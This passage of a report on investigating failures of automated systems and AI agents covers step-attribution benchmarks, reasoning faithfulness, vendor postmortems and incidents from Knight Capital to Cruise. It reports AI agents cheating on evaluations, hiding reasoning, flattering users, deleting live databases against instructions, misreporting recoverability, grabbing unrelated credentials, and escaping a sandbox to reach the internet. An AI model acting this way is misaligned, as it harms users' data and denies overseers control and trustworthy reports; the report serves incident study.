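A replay can mislead if the outside world has changed. If the courier has since corrected its delivery records, the agent will work from better information than it had on the day. Saved database replies help only until the agent makes a query it didn't make the first time. Reusing the customer's original messages can also mislead, because a slightly different answer from the agent might have led to a different conversation.

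If the supplier has since replaced the model, seeing the new one correctly refuse the payment does little to explain why the old one made it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that even with the original model, the result of a rerun may depend on the random seed, sampling settings or hidden routing between models.

Sometimes the relevant condition is outside the transcript. In the 2026 case, two unrelated changes made a separate Claude Code bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce, and one of them suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. So failing to reproduce a fault doesn't rule out a suspected cause. The shop could still compare tickets from before and after each change to the agent. That evidence is weaker, but collecting it doesn't require the old model.

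### Software that looks for the faulty step

When a run has hundreds of steps, a reviewer also has to decide which one to change. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find that step. Their benchmark, Who&When, uses failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. People marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent but only 14.2% for the exact step. The human annotators sometimes disagreed too.

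The benchmark's target is the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) try to find it by mapping which steps used information from earlier ones. Their system marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the run, and uses a model to judge which correction would have changed the result.

In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and another agent misread it at step 16 and left out *Demon Slayer*. The wrong total appeared at step 19. The system traced the error to step 16, which matched the human label.

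With the model GLM-5.2, the method found the exact step in 52.7% of the 184 Who&When cases and came within three steps in 71.7%. The best of seven rival methods found the exact step in 43.5%. The 52.7% is the highest exact-step score in Deng and colleagues' own comparison, which does not cover every method published in 2026.

Scores are higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted an error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only those it caused to fail, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 but classified the type of error correctly in only 41.0%.

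Inserted errors seem much easier to find than natural ones. When simply asked to read the whole log and name the step with the error, GLM-5.2 was right 69.7% of the time on the Pro sample, compared with 17.9% on Who&When. Some of the Pro data also contains information about where the error was inserted, and *BLADE* (2026) removes this before testing. For a real incident, the 52.7% is probably the better guide, which means the software picks the wrong step almost half the time.

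Human labels have limits too. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people annotate each of 486 failed runs, most of them from τ²-bench, the benchmark that includes the airline tests. At least two agreed on a usable label in 98.2% of the τ²-bench runs and 91.9% of the longer programming runs. Even high agreement doesn't prove that correcting the labeled step would have made the run succeed. A reviewer can test this by correcting the step and letting the agent continue from there. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does the reverse to create test data, restarting an agent at a random step with a prompt that tells it to make an error.

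For the refund agent, such software would probably point to the step where the agent requested the refund. That helps a reviewer who has 80 long transcripts to read. But the software searches only the run, so it can't find the engineer's mistaken assumption or the slow checks on refund totals.

### What a model's reasoning can establish

The chain of thought may show why the agent took that step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a 2025 OpenAI study in which an agent's reasoning described a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. A reviewer who finds such a passage has good evidence that the plan influenced the agent's actions. The same study found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour, so the value of this evidence depends on how the developer trained the model.

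The absence of a reason is much weaker evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers inserted hints about the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may do better or worse, but the refund agent's memory of earlier refunds could have influenced it even if its reasoning never mentions them.

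The reviewer also needs to know which reasoning the model still had available when it acted. The Claude Code bug that Anthropic struggled to reproduce kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. A full transcript could show a sensible reason at step 3 that was no longer in the model's input at step 40.

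One check is to edit the agent's reasoning and rerun it several times from that point. For example, if the agent wrote "no signature on file", the reviewer can correct that sentence and let the agent continue. If the agent still pays just as often, the sentence probably wasn't the reason it paid.

*Interpretability* research studies the computations inside a model instead of the text it produces. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway approximated the answer while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one. This is good evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its computation. But the researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and most of those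 were far simpler than a refund case.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat results from techniques that examine a model's internals as indicators of a cause, not automatic proof. The evidence is stronger if researchers suppress the suspected internal pattern and the failure rate falls. This test amounts to a replay with the change made inside the model. Only the supplier could run it, because the shop rents its model.

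### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A company with full access to its model can still struggle to find a cause. In August 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Started | Known extent | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
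| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted some outputs | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A bug disrupted the choice of the next token | 25 or 26 August (the post-mortem gives both) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and suspected for some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

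The faults masked one another partly because they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which together looked like a random decline. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, later ones probably would too. Some people had repeated problems as a result, while others saw none. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one misrouted message.

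An earlier repair had hidden the third fault. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software then picks one from the most likely. In December 2024, engineers noticed that this software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and they added a workaround. They later found that this happened because some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens as most probable.

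In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had solved the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for some configurations and some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The engineers had been right about the first cause, but their repair still made things worse, which is a good practical reason not to end a review at the first root cause found.

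Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step might not change a test's final score. The results were also noisy. At the initial misrouting rate of 0.8%, only about eight of every 1,000 test requests sent through the public service would have been misrouted. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about, and the engineers had no clear way to connect complaints to particular changes.

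Details in the complaints helped separate the faults. Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer pointed to corrupted output, a fault that did not affect versions of Claude sold through other companies' cloud platforms. For the token bug, engineers wrote a small program that reproduced the error on the specialised chips but gave correct results on ordinary processors. The bug was otherwise very hard to isolate because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

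Undoing a change is a kind of replay on the live service, but the result is hard to interpret when several faults overlap. Withdrawing the corrupted setting on 2 September would not have stopped complaints about misrouting, so a team looking only at total complaints might have thought the repair had failed. According to Anthropic's public status page *Model output quality* (2025), the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models only ten minutes before announcing that it had found the root causes.

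Anthropic never reproduced the token bug on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the change there as a precaution. The bug's role in that model's problems is therefore plausible but unproven, especially since engineers fixed the other two faults at around the same time. The account also comes from the company responsible, although it includes unflattering details.

Overlapping causes confused the company again in 2026, when three separate changes to Claude Code looked like one broad decline. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo independently analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Outsiders can use records like these to work out that behaviour has changed and when, even if they can't tell why.

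### Hindsight bias

Anthropic's timeline shows that complaints rose on the same day as the traffic change. The engineers didn't connect the two immediately, because the change was standard and complaints had been hard to distinguish from normal variation. A reviewer who already knows the two were connected can easily judge the engineers too harshly.

This is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He told some participants how the war had ended, and asked all of them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes from the background information alone. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about a third, while those told that the British had won put it at more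 than half. Hindsight bias distorts judgements of what people could have foreseen, unlike outcome bias, which affects judgements of whether a decision was good.

The agent paid ten refunds on the third day, twice the usual five. But if refunds vary randomly around five a day, a day with ten or more happens about once a month by chance, so the shop's reviewer can't fairly say that the bookkeeper ignored an obvious warning. A weekly total would have been much clearer, at about 70 refunds instead of 35, and the reviewer can fairly criticise the shop for not checking weekly totals.

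Later experiments found that warning people about hindsight bias does little, while asking them to explain how events could have turned out differently reduces it. Reviewers can also write the timeline in chronological order, recording only what each person could see at the time, and count how often the same warning sign appeared when nothing was wrong. They can give a colleague the records from the first three days, without revealing what followed, and ask what she would have done.

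Software that searches for errors needs a similar check. Who&When contains only failed runs, so a good score on it doesn't show how often a method would report an error in a successful run. The shop could mix correct refunds with wrong ones, without labeling them, and count how many "decisive errors" the software reports in the correct ones.

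## What inquiries into automated vehicles, trading and benefits systems found

Inquiries into five automated systems reported enough detail to examine what people could see before anyone knew the outcome. In three of the cases, someone had relevant information before the harm began.

Three of the systems followed fixed rules: a stockbroker's trading software, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment system. The other two, a test car from Uber and a robotaxi from Cruise, combined machine learning, which recognised objects, with rules that engineers wrote by hand. The fixed-rule cases matter for AI because their main failures had little to do with the type of software. People changed systems without testing them, ignored messages, and assumed someone else was checking. A company can make the same mistakes with a language model. The main difference is that a fixed-rule system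 normally does the same thing given the same input, so investigators can prove a cause without hundreds of replays.

| System | Early warning | When it stopped | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital's trading software | Automated emails from 8:01 a.m. on 1 August 2012 | The same morning | October 2013 |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers' advice in December 2014 | November 2019 | July 2023 |
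| Michigan's MiDAS | Complaints, then a federal lawsuit in April 2015 | August 2015 | December 2016 to August 2017 |
| Uber's test car | Operators caught using phones from April 2017 | The day after the crash of 18 March 2018 | November 2019 |
| Cruise's robotaxi | A staff message at 3:45 a.m. on 3 October 2023, hours after the crash | Permits suspended on 24 October 2023 | January 2024 |

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

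Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software mistakenly bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a legal order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets.

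The software split large customer orders into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had once done some of this work, stopping when it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted completed trades elsewhere in the program. They didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

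In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, old code that Knight meant to delete at the same time. But a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the setting switched on Power Peg, which turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

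Fixing the leftover code, the missing counter, the reused setting or the missed server would have prevented the accident.

Knight's own systems had produced a warning that morning. They sent 97 emails to a group of staff between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, each describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Whether staff should have noticed depends partly on how many similar emails they received on a normal morning, a figure that is not in the SEC order.

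When the market opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit had no effect because Knight had not connected it to the software that placed orders. The monitoring screen relied on people to notice a problem and didn't display the limits. Knight also had no procedure telling engineers when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair this one while it was trading.

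Knight's staff reasonably suspected the new code, but they made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, so disconnecting first and looking for the cause afterwards would have been far cheaper.

Knight could have improved its controls after an earlier loss. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight never considered whether it could stop wrong orders from its other systems. The two losses had different technical causes, but a limit on orders leaving the firm could have reduced both.

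The SEC published its findings after about 14 months. It was deciding a legal question, whether Knight broke a rule on controlling access to markets, so its order lists many missing controls but explains little about why the arrangements seemed reasonable to the people who worked there. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, its trading limits and its plans for responding to incidents.

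### Robodebt and its false averages

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

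A hypothetical claimant earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no income. Her $26,000 income for the year averages $1,000 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had $13,000 in undeclared income while on benefits and would demand repayment of most of her benefits. The method is accurate for people with steady pay, but people who need benefits for only part of a year rarely have it.

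The law based benefits on people's actual earnings in each fortnight. In December 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that using averages instead might not be lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that the cabinet nevertheless approved the scheme on the basis that it needed no change in the law.

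More warnings followed after the government automated the process in 2016. Thousands of people complained that the debts were wrong. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average did not prove that someone owed money. The government did not appeal. The tribunal didn't publish rulings at this level, and each ruling settled only one case, so officials could accept a defeat and keep sending the same kind of demand.

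The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, also examined the scheme in 2017. The Ombudsman's report recommended fairer procedures and clearer letters but did not resolve whether the debts were legal. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that the averaging was unlawful, but the department that had requested it never had it finalised.

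Court challenges by people with Robodebt debts led the government to ask the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, for an opinion in 2019. His advice was unfavourable, and in November the government stopped raising debts based only on averages, nearly five years after the first legal warning. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully demanded at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it.

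The formal investigation came later still, in August 2022, when a newly elected government set up the Royal Commission. In its July 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and made 57 recommendations, including a clear legal framework for automated decisions. By then the government had agreed to refund the money, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.

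Robodebt suggests that better triggers for investigation are not enough. The government already had legal advice, repeated complaints and lost appeals, any of which should have led to a review. But these went mostly to the officials responsible for the scheme, who could decide that each was an isolated problem. The Ombudsman was more independent but still depended on those officials for information.

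### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a similar method in October 2013, as part of a new computer system called MiDAS. The system looked for differences between claimants' records and their employers' records. In some cases it spread a worker's pay evenly across three months, so people who had honestly claimed benefits for the weeks between jobs appeared to have been working during those weeks.

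The state also used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, which went further than Robodebt. The system sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about why they had claimed the money, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within about ten days, it could issue a fraud finding against them without anyone reviewing the case. They then had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. Many people learned of the finding only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline to appeal had passed.

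Complaints reached lawyers and journalists, and claimants filed a federal lawsuit in April 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that August. Pressure from the lawsuit, state auditors and a member of Congress then led it to review its old decisions.

It started with 22,427 findings that the software had made alone and reversed 20,965 of them, or 93%. By August 2017 it had completed a larger review with the following results:

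| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together these come to about 44,000 false accusations, or 70% of the findings reviewed. The figures cover only people the agency had accused of fraud, so they don't measure how often MiDAS was wrong about claimants in general. Someone whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money, because an honest mistake can lead to an overpayment.

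Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the lower error rate in the second group doesn't establish that human involvement halved the problem. Even if people did help, a process that wrongly accuses someone of fraud 44% of the time is unacceptable.

The agency could have exposed the fault in the first week by reviewing ten of the software's findings at random. If 85% of the findings were wrong, a reviewer would expect to find eight or nine bad ones in that sample, and would find at least five about 99.9% of the time. The system ran for almost two years, and the review took about two more. Claimants received about $21 million in refunds, and a separate lawsuit ended in a $20 million settlement in 2022. Michigan also changed its law in 2017 to reduce the penalties.

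### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe

The vehicle cases involve much shorter periods. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

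| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
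| 1.2 | Recognised that a collision was imminent, and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software discarded an object's past movements every time it reclassified the object, so it never built up a record of somebody walking steadily across the road. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. But Uber had trained its human operators for this hazard using motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

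Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely, not just to make the impact less severe.

The pause may have mattered less than it seems, and recognising the pedestrian sooner would have helped much more than removing it. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact, and there was a limit on how quickly its braking could increase. Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking at once within that limit, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been in the low twenties. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

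The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its own system on, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly, and it had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre, repeated the situation on a test track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

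The operator was meant to be the main safeguard. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB treated this as more than one person's failing. Research consistently finds that people are poor at monitoring automation, and get worse at it when the automation rarely fails. Uber had signs of the problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it rarely checked, and usually only after someone had reported a colleague. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. During the same period it went from two operators per car to one, partly to run more cars.

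A camera in each car filmed the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this operator's videos before the crash. The company had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017. A supervisor who watched even a few random recordings each week could have learned how common phone use was.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. All six recommendations went to organisations: two to the federal road safety agency, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities, and one to Uber. Prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

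The investigation took 20 months, but Uber had resumed testing after nine. It returned to using two operators, installed cameras that sounded a chime if the driver looked away, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also removed the one-second pause and changed the software to remember an object's movements. In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. This is encouraging, but engineers can usually prevent a crash in simulation when they know its exact details in advance.

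The machine-learned part of the system probably had difficulty classifying an unusual sight, a person beside a bicycle at night. But engineers had decided to discard the movement history, delay the braking and switch off the Volvo's safeguard. An investigator who blamed the crash on a bad classification would have missed those decisions.

### Cruise's crash and what it told regulators

On 2 October 2023 a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The incident raised separate questions about why the car moved again and why regulators did not get a full account of it.

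Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to answer the first question and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to answer the second. The company filed both reports with a California regulator less than four months after the crash (Cruise, 2024).

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the first impact either. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the car would have had to start braking by then to avoid hitting her. It started braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

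The car stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. But the software had lost track of the woman's position and wrongly concluded that something had hit the car from the side. The car should have stayed where it was, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane. Because its map had mislabelled the lane's edge, it tried to pull over anyway, driving about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 mph.

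The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. The software never identified the person underneath, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

By Cruise's count, this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. That record was some evidence of how often the cars hit people, but almost none of what they would do after hitting someone, which Cruise could have learned only through deliberate tests. Cruise later recalled its 950 driverless cars to change the software.

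Outsiders can't check all of Exponent's work. Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre at Stanford Law School, criticised the heavy redactions in the public version and noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants. But the main conclusions are plausible, and they are unflattering to the company that paid for them.

Quinn Emanuel's report describes how news of the dragging spread inside Cruise. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the car had moved. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement for reporters saying that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. They did not yet know this was wrong. A full video of the crash was available by 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's systems notified nobody until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues on a company chat channel that the car had moved again with the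 woman underneath.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with regulators, including some of the people who gave the briefings. They decided to play the video without explaining it, expecting officials to ask questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The company also kept giving journalists a shorter video that ended before its car hit the woman.

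Quinn Emanuel attributed this to poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a preoccupation with correcting early news reports that had blamed Cruise for the first collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day, so the regulator's sanction triggered the review, not the injury or the chat message.

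The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, but no regulators. They could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, and they concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead. That conclusion now looks too generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted in an agreement with the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

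After the pedestrian incident, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Luu's *Cruise report*, a commentary that summarizes the findings, argues that the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than at most large companies. If so, AI developers have good reason to study this case. A company's own staff may consider its first account of an incident honest even though it leaves out the fact that matters most to everyone else. A reviewer can reduce this risk by writing down what the system did after the first failure and checking that the company has described it in words to every outside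 party.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Federal investigators have since turned to companies that are still expanding, especially Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. American drivers must normally stop for such a bus. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car.

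The car didn't hit anyone, so the federal crash-reporting rules did not apply. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration still opened an investigation in October, less than a month after the event, based on a news report. This is a good example of a near miss triggering an investigation.

More evidence came from Austin, Texas, where school buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. By early December the school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five happened in November, after Waymo had told the district it had updated the software. Waymo did not control the cameras' footage, and without it the company might have believed that its first repair had worked.

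Waymo's December 2025 recall changed the software on 3,067 vehicles. The school district reported further violations afterwards, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. Waymo argued that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That could well be true, but a low injury crash rate does not excuse a specific fault, particularly one that every car in the fleet can repeat because they all run the same software.

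The road safety agency also asked Tesla for information in June 2025, after videos appeared to show its new robotaxis in Austin breaking traffic rules. In October the agency opened a wider investigation into whether cars using Tesla's driver-assistance software had run red lights and made other illegal manoeuvres.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle. Within days, the road safety agency opened another investigation to examine whether the car had been cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. Waymo reported that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

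In the Cruise case, Exponent also compared the car with a human driver, but only from the moment the danger appeared. A careful driver might already have slowed down on seeing a school, a crowd of children and a line of parked cars. Investigators therefore need to examine the car's speed in the minute before the child appeared, as well as its reaction in the final second.

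## What reviews of language models and AI agents found

The companies that build language models have written most of the reviews of them and chosen what to publish. Road-safety investigators, by contrast, can look into a crash without the carmaker's consent. Some of the company reviews are still candid. In the two that give the most detail about what led up to the event, people inside the company had noticed something wrong before the event that prompted the review.

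### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more flattering. The new version also endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, concluded two days later that the behaviour was unacceptable, and began restoring the old version on 28 April. Its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, even though it reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

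OpenAI's fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), traces the flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not describe any experiment that removed one change at a time.

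OpenAI was more definite about the decision to launch. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged flattery specifically. No launch test measured flattery, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the test results and user feedback, and it launched because the results and feedback were good.

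Those numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and the update had partly trained the model to give answers that users like. A more flattering model would therefore do better in both training and the trial. The testers' doubts deserved extra weight because they didn't depend on users' approval.

OpenAI admitted that it was wrong to launch the model and changed its criteria. Concerns about a model's behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch even if the user trial is favourable and the only evidence against the model is a tester's judgement. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared its second to a good post-mortem of an outage.

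OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts, or how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. If they have doubts about every release, blocking launches over those doubts would be impractical. A less burdensome rule would be to require a written answer to each tester's reservation before launch, so someone would have had to find out what "slightly off" meant.

### Agents that deleted live systems

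The GPT-4o update changed what the model wrote, and OpenAI could undo it in about a day. An agent with access to a company's systems can do damage that is much harder to reverse.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, promised a post-mortem and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Most of what outsiders know comes from posts by the two men.

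PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a similar loss in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. Crane said the agent was working on a test system when a credential failed, so it searched for another and found one in an unrelated file. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Crane also published a list the agent wrote of the rules it had broken, but an explanation written afterwards is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

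PocketOS used one company's agent, a second company's model and a third company's servers. The agent chose to delete the data, the credential allowed it to, and the backups were stored where the same command could erase them. A proper review would have needed records from all of these companies, but none had a mandate to investigate the others.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption the previous December to a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent fix a problem by itself, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that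 the interruption affected only one service in one region.

Both accounts can be true, because the outage required both an agent that chose to delete the environment and permissions that allowed it. Narrower permissions would have stopped the agent, so Amazon has good grounds for calling the broad permissions a cause. But the argument that a person could have done the same leaves out how often a person would. Amazon could measure how often Kiro does by giving it the same problem a few hundred times in a copy of the system. If Kiro deleted the environment in 5% of the runs and experienced engineers almost never did, calling the outage "user error" would be misleading.

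The answer matters less to Amazon than to its customers. Amazon responded by requiring a second person to approve changes to live systems, which should catch a bad deletion whether a person or an AI proposes it. But if Kiro tends to delete environments, everyone who uses it needs to know. According to the *Financial Times*, Amazon wrote an internal post-mortem, so it did review the event formally, but outsiders have only the press reports and the company's rebuttal.

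### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published much more about the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, including enough dates to work out which triggers would have applied beforehand. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents could still get software from a shared internal package service, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report.

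| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
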